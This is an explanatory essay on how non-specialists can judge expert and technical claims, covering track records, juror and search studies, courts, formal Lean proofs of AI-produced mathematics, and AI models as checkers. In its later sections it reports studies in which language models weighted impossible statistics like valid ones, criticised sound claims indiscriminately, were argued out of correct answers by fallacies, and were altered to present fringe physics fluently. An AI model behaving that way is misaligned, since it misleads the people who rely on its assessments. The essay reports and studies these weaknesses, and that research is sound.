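You also need to know how well someone without expertise would have done. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a person who forecasts dry weather every day will be right 90% of the time. An economist who correctly predicts whether unemployment will rise or fall in eight of ten quarters is more impressive, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well only about 5% of the time. But if a newspaper picked her as the most successful of 100 forecasters, luck could easily explain her record, since about five of the 100 would do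 as well by tossing coins. A fair test would count only the predictions she makes after being picked.

Someone can also fake a track record by hiding failures. A tipster emails 1,600 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half the same way. After four rounds, 100 people have seen him make four correct predictions in a row, though he knows nothing about shares. They could protect themselves by asking to see every prediction he has sent to anyone.

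Some successes are very hard to explain as luck. Goldman's example is the first Moon landing, because countless sequences of steps would have failed to get a spacecraft there. He adds that once people have proved their expertise, we can reasonably extend some trust to those they train or recommend. We should trust them less than the proven experts, since good experts aren't always good teachers.

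Nobody has compiled a track record for most experts, so Guerrero proposes a public database run by a neutral body. It would list experts' qualifications, past successes and evidence about their integrity, such as whether they had faked data, misrepresented opponents or sold opinions that contradicted their other statements. Courts and journalists could choose experts from it at random, so neither side could pick a favourable one. Guerrero admits it would be hard to fund the database without corrupting it.

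### Does it take an expert to judge an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant but doubts that non-specialists can use them when they most need to. In a long public dispute, both sides have fluent speakers and people with impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences and sided with those casting doubt on climate science. Each side also accuses the other of acting for money.

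Levy's best example is agreement among experts. People who reject the consensus on climate change often admit that it exists but attribute it to groupthink. Answering them requires knowing whether climate scientists rely on one another too much. Some reliance is normal, since even biologists accept much of evolutionary theory on trust, and the right amount varies by field. Levy thinks only someone who knows the field well can judge that amount. He expects a layperson's judgment to be at least as unreliable as that of the experts Ballantyne calls trespassers.

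According to Levy, people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a think tank will trust its fellows. Checking credentials more carefully won't help people who start by trusting the wrong institutions.

An experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues, which Anderson describes, supports part of this. They showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science, and asked whether each was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The answers depended on what the author had concluded and on the reader's values:

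| Author's conclusion about global warming | Egalitarian, communitarian readers who agreed | Hierarchical, individualist readers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 89% | 23% |
| Low risk | 51% | 86% |

Anderson thinks ordinary people can judge experts but fail to because partisan media and divided communities make them less willing. Levy attributes these failures to a lack of ability. The experiment can't settle this, because people who ignore good evidence about experts may be either unwilling or unable to use it.

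Goldman's own examples give mixed support to Levy:

- **The eclipse.** Anyone can see whether it happens, so no expertise is needed. Levy accepts that some records are this easy to check, but replies that such disputes don't last: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".
- **Repairs.** You can feel whether an air conditioner is working again. But Levy points out that when a mechanic replaces your brake pads, the new ones may work perfectly even if the old ones didn't need replacing. To find out whether he replaces too many, you would have to compare many mechanics and allow for differences between their customers.
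- **Creationists.** Goldman says he wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes they depend more on their leaders. But he also assumes that the novice knows about as much as most philosophers do about how each group forms its beliefs. Many novices don't, so this example helps Levy.
- **Cancer drugs.** A reader can easily see who paid for a study. Deciding how much the money affected the result is much harder.

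Levy seems right about long disputes in which both sides have money and skilled advocates. His argument is weaker for the many claims that no one has publicly disputed. For example, the first person to check who wrote a leaflet about a food supplement may find that the writer has no training and owns the supplement company.

He also makes our existing trust sound more arbitrary than it is. Some of it starts from things anyone can check, such as eclipse predictions. Goldman starts from such checks and extends trust from proven experts to their students, though getting from astronomy to a disputed claim about climate takes several steps. If there are three independent steps and each is 90% reliable, the whole chain is only about 73% reliable.

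Levy would rather improve the signs people use to decide whom to trust than teach people to read those signs better. As towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He wants something similar for information, so that the sources people already trust are more often reliable.

### What jurors rely on

Jurors often have to judge a forensic examiner's claim that a fingerprint or bite mark matches the defendant. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues tested what affects how strong jurors find this evidence. The examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect. Scientific testing of the method had a limited effect among online participants and none in a realistic jury simulation. The sophistication of the technology made no difference.

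Deferring to experience is a poor way to weigh the evidence, because experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. An examiner who has compared bite marks for twenty years may never have found out which of her matches were wrong. Testing the method on marks whose source the testers know would show how often it fails.

*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes further experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer, who had also worked on the earlier study. His mock jurors watched a video of a trial and then discussed it. The expert's experience again seemed to influence them more than validation of the method, but it didn't seem to affect their verdicts. In another experiment, the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This concession made bite-mark evidence less persuasive but fingerprint analysis more credible, perhaps because jurors already trusted fingerprints.

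Jurors seem to use an examiner's track record when they are given one. In one experiment in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020), 1,398 people read a transcript of a mock trial that depended on a forensic examiner's evidence. They were less likely to convict when the examiner had done badly on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners analyse samples without knowing that they are being tested. So the jurors in the other studies may have relied on experience partly because nobody told them how often the examiner was right.

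### Searching online

Media literacy teachers often advise people to check doubtful claims against other sources. This advice has had mixed results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they found the speakers less credible.

But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found the opposite in five experiments on news. They asked Americans to judge popular articles, most of them published within the previous two or three days, and had six professional fact-checkers judge the same articles. In two experiments, one group searched online and another didn't. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table shows how much searching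 changed the percentage of ratings that called an article true:

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 points | +2.1 points |
| 3. Same people, months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Same people, articles about covid-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points |
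| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 points | +15 points |

The increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments were too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, searching made people more likely to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

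In the last experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what Google showed people. When they looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site among the results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief rose mainly among people who saw poor sources. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison can't prove the poor results caused the belief, because people who get such results may differ in other ways.

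Aslett and colleagues note that unreliable sites often reuse one another's stories. A reader who finds the same claim on five of them may mistake this for independent agreement when four of the sites copied it from the fifth.

The words people searched for made a large difference to what they found. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. This was partly because the original article often came up, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded. One false article warned that covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without that word did.

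## Having the claim checked by others

An online search finds only what people have already published, and for a new claim that may be nothing reliable. Somebody then has to examine the claim itself. Five kinds of outside check differ in what they can catch and in how much they leave you to trust:

| Check | What it can catch | What it costs | What you still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist reader | Bad methods and faulty reasoning | Hours of an expert's time | That the reader was competent and the data are real |
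| Opposed experts in court | Weak points that one side wants to expose | Two experts, lawyers and days of argument | That both sides had good experts and the jury could judge between them |
| A plain-language rule | Important facts buried in difficult prose | The writer's time and a regulator's | That the plain statements are true |
| A machine-checked proof | Any invalid step in a mathematical proof | Once years of work, now sometimes hours | The checking program, the starting assumptions and the wording of the theorem |
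| An AI model | Many kinds of error, if you ask it to look for them | Minutes | That it noticed what matters and used sound sources |

### Editors and the Sokal hoax

Alan Sokal sent a hoax article on quantum gravity to *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal that did not then use outside reviewers. Its editors did not ask a physicist to read the article, which suggested that even π was not constant and universal. Sokal revealed the hoax in another magazine as soon as the article appeared, and said that any physics student should have recognised it as a spoof. The editors replied that they had found the article odd and had asked him to cut much of it. They published it because they took it for a sincere attempt by a physicist to engage with their field.

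The hoax showed that publication in *Social Text* was no evidence that an article's physics was right. The editors had relied on Sokal's genuine credentials and on conclusions they liked. Sokal later wrote that publication alone proved much less than many people thought, and did not show that the whole field was empty. He had sent one article to one journal, so nobody knows how many others would have turned it down. The hoax is also weak evidence about journals that do use specialist reviewers, since a physicist would have rejected this article on the first page.

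### Experts reading fraudulent papers

A careful fraud is harder to catch than a spoof. Windsor, Dickson and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested 23 experts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Each expert read four published papers from their own field, which was biology, chemistry, computer science or materials science. Journals had retracted two of the four because of faked data, manipulated images or similar fraud. The researchers removed the authors' names and the retraction notices, and gave the experts up to two and a half hours for each pair of papers. The experts then said whether they thought each paper was deceptive:

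| Expert's verdict | Retracted papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 18 | 18 |
| Not deceptive | 28 | 28 |

The experts were right in 46 of 92 judgements (50%), no better than chance. They correctly identified 39% of the retracted papers and 61% of the others, but the second figure was higher only because they called most papers honest. They were as likely to call a sound paper deceptive as a fraudulent one, so their verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1.

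The study was small, and a true accuracy of 55% could easily have produced the same result. Anyone with a master's degree or five years' work in one of the four broad fields counted as an expert, so a chemist may have been reading about a branch of chemistry she had never worked in. All the frauds had also got past the journals' own reviewers, so the study left out any clumsy enough for a reviewer to stop.

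The result still makes sense, because a researcher who invents data can choose numbers that look right, and the average differences in style between fraudulent and honest papers are too small to identify many of the fraudulent ones. To find out whether the experiment happened, someone has to examine the original records or repeat the work.

So it matters what you ask a specialist. A toxicologist who reads the article about the food additive can only guess whether the rats existed, but she can tell you whether a study like this one, if it was done honestly, would support the conclusion, and whether other laboratories have found the same thing.

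### Opposed experts in court

A court lets each side call its own experts and question the other side's, so it doesn't rely on one specialist's reading. But jurors, who aren't specialists, must still choose between the experts. Hans (2025) recalls in *Juries Judging Science* that the American judge Learned Hand described this problem in 1901.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, and expected cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose any they let through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing these safeguards and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

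In one experiment, judges read about a study that a psychologist wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as having no control group. The judges were as likely to admit the flawed studies as the sound one. Of the lawyers who read the same materials, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the sound study's methods as often as the flawed ones'. A jury can't use objections that lawyers would raise against any study to judge whether a particular one is sound.

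Cross-examination helped mock jurors notice a missing control group, but only when the questioner understood the science. It did not help them see that a test measured the wrong thing or gave inconsistent results. Opposing experts often made jurors doubt both witnesses, whether or not the first expert's research was sound. Jurors did better in an experiment where the opposing expert used a visual display to show them the flaws and explain why these undermined the conclusion.

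Hans describes experiments in which an opposing expert had more effect. A defence expert who said that a fingerprint was too poor to identify anyone, or that it ruled out the defendant, cancelled the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. General testimony about error rates worked less well. In another study, though, a witness who described research on the limits of matching guns to bullets reduced the impact of the prosecution's firearms examiner.

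A successful rebuttal doesn't always help the jury. Suppose 80 of 100 prosecution experts are right, and an opposing witness persuades the jury to ignore all 100. The jury avoids 20 mistakes but loses 80 pieces of good evidence. A safeguard has to reduce trust in the wrong experts more than in the right ones, which happened only sometimes in the experiments.

### What happens in real trials

Research on real trials looks more reassuring. In a classic American study, judges recorded the verdict they would have given in jury trials, and agreed with the jury 78% of the time. Hans reports that later studies also found substantial agreement, and that judges and juries disagreed about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If jurors often reached the wrong verdict because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should have disagreed with judges more often in the complex cases.

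This argument assumes that judges follow complex evidence better than jurors do. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology, and Kovera's judges missed the same flaws as her jurors. A judge and jury may agree because the same expert misled them both. Their agreement suggests that juries do about as well as judges, but it is weaker evidence that either gets the science right.

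The legal scholar Richard Lempert studied 13 complex trials in detail and found 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. He blamed the lawyers or the judge for much of what went wrong in the others. Opposing experts can't correct a misleading claim if one side fails to call the right witness. In an asbestos case, for example, an expert for the plaintiffs said that their lung disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies from person to person, so the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected.

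Jurors also help one another. Researchers filmed 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors who had understood the evidence explained it to the others during discussions and tended to have the most influence. Jurors there may put questions to witnesses, and they asked experts 257. Only about 6% of these questions were about credentials or experience, and a third were about what had caused the injury or damage. These results are more encouraging than those of the small mock trial, in which jurors fell back on credentials when the testimony was complex.

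Hans and her colleagues measured this effect with mock juries assessing DNA evidence. Jurors with less formal education understood less of the evidence at first and gained the most from the discussion. Notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary improved understanding, as did a checklist of points to decide. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference in this one-hour trial, though they have helped in other studies.

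Discussion can spread only knowledge that someone in the group already has. In a survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could explain why a study needs a control group. If jurors were a random sample, practically every jury of 12 would include at least one person who could explain this, but that juror would still have to notice that this study had no control group.

### Rules that make the writer explain

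A regulator can also require writers to make their documents easier to understand. Since October 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to use plain English in the cover page, summary and risk section of a prospectus, the document in which a company offers its shares or bonds to the public. Companies should use short sentences, everyday words and active verbs, and avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives. The company then has to work out what a clause means once, instead of leaving thousands of investors to try.

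*Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) compared what companies wrote before and after the rule. It found that companies wrote more plainly afterwards, and that small investors traded more in the shares of companies whose annual reports had become plainer. But the rule applied to every company at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison, and online trading was spreading in the same years. The study also doesn't show that the small investors made better decisions.

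At first, the commission only encouraged plain English in annual reports. The reports in Li's sample, which ended in 2004, were hard to read on average.

A plain-language rule lets more people check a statement, though it can't make the statement true. Any investor can use the sentence "We have never made a profit", and if a company falsely writes "We have always made a profit", readers can disprove it from the company's accounts. But readers may trust the plain version too readily, as they did in the experiments on easy scientific texts.

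### A proof that few people can read

Mathematics now has a check that doesn't require anyone to understand the text. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released new results that one of its unreleased AI models had produced on 372 mathematical problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open questions in computer science. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation will do.

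Suppose you have to give each town on a map one of many colours. Each rule links two towns and gives the colour the second must have for each possible colour of the first. If you can obey all the rules at once, finding out how is easy, because choosing a colour for one town fixes the colours of every town connected to it. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is "NP-hard" even to tell a map where you can obey only 99% of the rules from one where you can obey no more than 1%. That means a fast way to tell them apart would also solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

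Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said that its citations were often irrelevant and that it used earlier work without explaining how this got round known obstacles. She called its central construction "some alien craziness". Aaronson wrote the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. He was still fairly sure that the proof was valid, because it came with a certificate in Lean.

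### How a short program checks a long proof

Lean is a formal language for writing mathematics, together with a program that checks it. A proof on paper skips steps that the author expects readers to fill in, but a proof in Lean has to supply every one of them. Here is a complete example, which proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

`example (m n : Nat) : ∃ k, 2*m + 2*n = 2*k := ⟨m + n, by omega⟩`

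The part before `:=` is the statement that for any whole numbers m and n, there is a number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. The part after it is the proof, which uses m + n as the value of k and calls a standard routine named omega to fill in the arithmetic. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of the completed proof against a fixed list of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

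The kernel checks a million-step proof the same way it checks a short one, regardless of who wrote it or whether they were honest or understood what they were doing. An outsider who could never follow the Unique Games paper can still see whether the kernel accepts its proof, and so can check part of a claim that otherwise only experts could assess.

You have to know that the kernel checked the right thing. Somebody could change the theorem slightly, or add the conclusion to the list of axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, describes a tool called Comparator that guards against both. A mathematician writes the statement in one file, and the proof goes in another. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

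This guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, and on the computer and its operating system working properly. The user can reduce the risk of a kernel error by checking the proof with a second kernel, since a false proof would then have to pass both.

### Why mathematicians wanted this

Human reviewers sometimes can't fully check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. It relied on so much computer calculation that a team of reviewers, after several years, said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Hales turned to formal proof to convince the world. The mathematician Peter Scholze used it to make sure for himself that a difficult argument of his own was right.

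Formally checking a proof used to be very slow. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) cites an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, a 250-page proof would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. OpenAI's formal check of its 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took 17 hours.

### What the program cannot check

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the claim in the paper. Suppose someone wants to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. They mistakenly write the formal statement only for whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3. No such n exists, so there are no solutions to rule out, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of one or two lines that doesn't prove Fermat's theorem.

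Definitions can cause subtler trouble. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. This is convenient for programmers, but a statement that uses subtraction may mean something its author didn't intend.

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August. This is far less work than reading the proofs. The August release had twelve formal statements to compare with the prose, while the papers ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

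Suppose, to use invented figures, that the kernel wrongly accepts one proof in 100,000 and that one formal statement in 50 doesn't match its paper. Almost all the remaining doubt is then about whether the statement matches the paper. Running a second kernel would barely reduce that doubt, but a specialist might remove most of it by spending an hour comparing the two.

Four days after the October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for new mathematics. According to the release notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A non-specialist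 therefore has good reason to be more confident in the Unique Games result, which has a certificate, than in a result from the same release without one.

A proof checker also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found solutions in papers he hadn't known about. Those solutions could all have passed a proof checker.

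For most technical arguments, a formal proof would settle only part of the question, because they aren't pure mathematics. Trying to write one would have exposed the fraction in Lucas's paper that had to be both less than 1 and greater than 1. In the mortgage example, the bank would have had to write down the assumption that defaults are independent, where an investor could see it. But Lucas and Moll's limit would still have passed, because their mistake was in the words and not the mathematics.

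### AI models as checkers

Readers may want to ask an AI model about claims that nobody can turn into a formal proof. Moshkovitz used OpenAI's Astra as a reading aid. She asked it what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. She could judge that answer because she knew the field.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice bad evidence on their own. They used six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate. In the most informative cases, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how that source supported its figure.

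Sometimes the support included a statistic that could not be right. For example, one source claimed, based on a sample of 2,400 customers, that the true share lay within a range 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size gives a range about 3.5 points wide.

When the researchers showed a model only the claim and asked for a statistical review, the model identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. But no model caught a subtler flaw in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every sound claim they saw, so a model's criticism is no evidence against a claim unless it identifies a specific flaw that you or someone else can confirm.

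In the discussions, where nobody had asked for a review, the models gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. The table shows how far the lone source moved each model's estimate. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the lone source's figure. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the model a checklist of the exact errors to look for.

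| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures suggest a better result. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. However, the checklist is unrealistic, since a reader who already knew which error to look for would hardly need the model. A general instruction to think critically made no meaningful difference.

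Sham methods influenced the models less. A source that used technical jargon from the wrong field had hardly more influence than one that gave no support. But when the models were asked only which source was most credible, and not for an estimate, OLMo chose the one with the misplaced jargon and statistics 78% of the time, while the other models chose it 26% to 37% of the time.

Some older models were also persuaded by bad arguments. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from mid-2025 that used up to three fallacious arguments to try to talk models out of correct answers. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted false appeals to authority 39% of the time, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-V3.

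### Knowing what not to read

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn from text and have never belonged to a community of specialists. They consider this a more basic shortcoming than a lack of statistical care, because scientists, they say, learn which papers to ignore by working and talking with other specialists. Harry Collins, the sociologist who helped define interactional expertise, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. A physicist may quickly dismiss a fringe paper because she knows how her colleagues regard such work, even if the paper has all the usual equations and references.

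On well-known questions this may not matter much, because most online writing about physics reflects mainstream views. Two physicists on the team marked GPT-5.1's answers to 11 questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. They gave marks between 6 and 10 out of 10, averaging about 7.9.

Collins also asked a group of chatbots to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal. It involved a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun and a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, but only one or two of the chatbots noticed this problem. None pointed out that the detector could not have picked up the black hole. However, Collins hadn't asked them to check the claim. While doing another task, Pradhan and Goley's models also missed flaws that they could find when asked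 to look.

The team then tested versions of ChatGPT they had altered to present fringe physics as accepted science. The physicists gave these answers 2 marks or fewer, but the answers were as fluent as the ordinary ones. The team members who weren't physicists say they couldn't have told the difference without help.

This shows that a reader can't judge a chatbot by how its answers sound. It less clearly supports the argument about social knowledge, since the unaltered model gave mostly mainstream answers without any contact with physicists. The argument seems strongest for new or obscure claims, where a model has little to go on except the claim and a few papers, which may all come from the same small group. Companies have also replaced the models used in the tests, and newer ones may catch more.

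If you ask a model about the food additive article, it is better to give it one claim at a time and ask for the most serious specific error. You might learn that the article compares 40 treated rats with only five untreated ones, which you can check in the article. If the answer is only that the methods seem rigorous, you have another opinion, and you would first have to establish whether the model is reliable.

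## Deciding how much to believe when the checks run out

Suppose you have found the weakest step in the food additive article, looked up the author and asked a toxicologist, and you still can't tell whether the additive is harmful. You could accept what most toxicologists think, suspend judgement, or move your earlier estimate slightly towards the article's conclusion.

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, the philosopher Jonathan Matheson treats suspending judgement as one form of deference. Deferring means believing the experts' view when a clear majority share one, and not believing any particular answer when they are widely divided. A reader who picks a side anyway is relying on her own judgement, even if eminent people are on that side.

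You can suspend judgement about a claim without giving it a 50% chance. If one of four people stole your bicycle and you have no idea which, you can give each a 25% chance and accuse nobody. Sometimes you can't give even a rough number. The philosopher Heather Battaly, whose view Levy (2023) discusses in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, gives the example of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Nobody is reliable about this yet, so you may guess, but you shouldn't believe your guess. Levy adds that you need experts to tell you even this much, because you can't use common sense to rule out that such life is certain or that it is vanishingly unlikely.

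If you find arguments for true conclusions convincing slightly more often than arguments for false ones, it makes sense to move your estimate a little when an argument convinces you. In some fields, you may find both kinds equally convincing.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

A friend complained to Scott Alexander that most people lack the skill of believing arguments, meaning they won't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided this skill would be a disaster for most people. He explains why in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

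When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposed drastically rewriting ancient history. The argument seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He changed his mind like this for several more rounds.

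He escaped by reading other writers of the same kind. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right. De Morgan's thousand flies had the same effect. You can use this method as a test without knowing any archaeology. If four incompatible theories all convince you, at least three of the arguments have convinced you of something false.

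Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what archaeology professors say about it. If someone gives him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", applying to knowledge the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure. He argues that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true (it has a likelihood ratio of 1), and he should ignore it.

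The justification is sound, but Alexander goes further than it supports when he says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right. If you gave a theory a 2% chance before you heard the argument, you should still give it 2%, not zero. The rule also covers only the feeling of being convinced, not other kinds of evidence, such as somebody digging up a buried city where the theory predicted one.

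Alexander trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people are right to be more stubborn, since any politician or dishonest salesman could otherwise talk them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, but this protects false beliefs as well as true ones, because what sounds weird depends on where you grew up. He notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

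A law student who commented on the post described a case where stubbornness may have helped. While researching the history of eugenics, the student had read legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation that seemed very convincing. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law, and the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he had found flaws in the arguments or simply refused to be persuaded, and the student admits that Butler may just have been lucky.

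### Whether such a reader can be corrected

A reader who ignores every convincing argument in a field will also ignore the new ones that are sound. If everybody did this, nobody would correct mistakes.

Alexander's answer for medicine is to let specialists judge which studies to believe. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies and, almost immediately afterwards, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong. If those figures are right, a doctor who acted on every new study would follow between one and nine wrong ones for each right one. Doctors do better to wait until other researchers have repeated the work and specialist institutions have reviewed it. A specialist who can tell good studies from bad should change her mind when she reads a good one, but you can wait until she and her colleagues have changed theirs. Because of the delay, some patients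 will miss a treatment that works while it is still under review.

Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, also suggests investigating without making your beliefs depend on the result. He compares this to a school science class testing Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Pupils do these experiments to understand the law. The experiments often go wrong, but nobody concludes that Hooke was mistaken. Levy suggests reading challenges to expert opinion in the same spirit. You expect to meet arguments you can't answer, just as you expect pictures in a book of optical illusions to fool you.

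Levy calls this engaging dogmatically, but he accepts that failures can add up if they are numerous and varied. He doubts that anyone can say exactly how much each failure should count, but an example with invented figures illustrates the idea. Suppose you are 99% sure of a law, and a classroom test of it fails 30% of the time if the law is true and 90% of the time if it is false. One failure should lower your confidence to 97%, and four independent failures to 55%. If the same worn spring caused all four, you learn nothing new from the last three. Even after many failures, Levy thinks you should consult people with different biases and more expertise before doubting the law.

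A reader who follows his method and discounts her own objections will give up fewer true beliefs, but he admits that she will also miss more of the experts' real mistakes.

Both answers assume that somebody else will find those mistakes. Alexander accepts that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. He also thinks they are the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. Levy gives examples of useful outsiders. AIDS activists learned the language of virology and influenced research on the disease. Critics of evolution have helped biologists even when their objections were bad, by pointing to gaps that the biologists then filled.

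The philosopher Dan Williams challenges this view with the case of Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer who rejected the educated consensus that women were intellectually inferior. If people should defer to the authorities of their time, she seems to have been irrational. Levy, in *Response to Commentators*, accepts that his view has uncomfortable results for dissenters. But he thinks Wollstonecraft was in a rare position where orthodox opinion deserved less weight for her than for most women. She could also judge some of the evidence herself, from the women she knew, whereas a layperson who rejects string theory has no comparable evidence.

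### Acting without being sure

You often have to act before you know what to believe, and the right action depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose acting on a false claim costs 10 and ignoring a true one costs 2, in whatever units you like, while the right choice costs nothing. If the probability that the claim is true is p, then on average:

- acting costs 10 × (1 − p);
- ignoring the claim costs 2 × p.

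The two are equal when p is 10/12, so you should act only if the claim is more than about 83% likely to be true. If you swap the costs, the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 17%. The general rule is:

threshold = cost of acting on a false claim ÷ (cost of acting on a false claim + cost of ignoring a true one)

Suppose you read two technical articles and give each a 30% chance of being right. One says the heart drug you take doesn't work. Stopping the drug could lead to a heart attack if the article is wrong, while continuing only wastes money if it's right. The other says an additive in one brand of biscuit damages the kidneys. Switching brands is a small nuisance, but kidney damage is serious.

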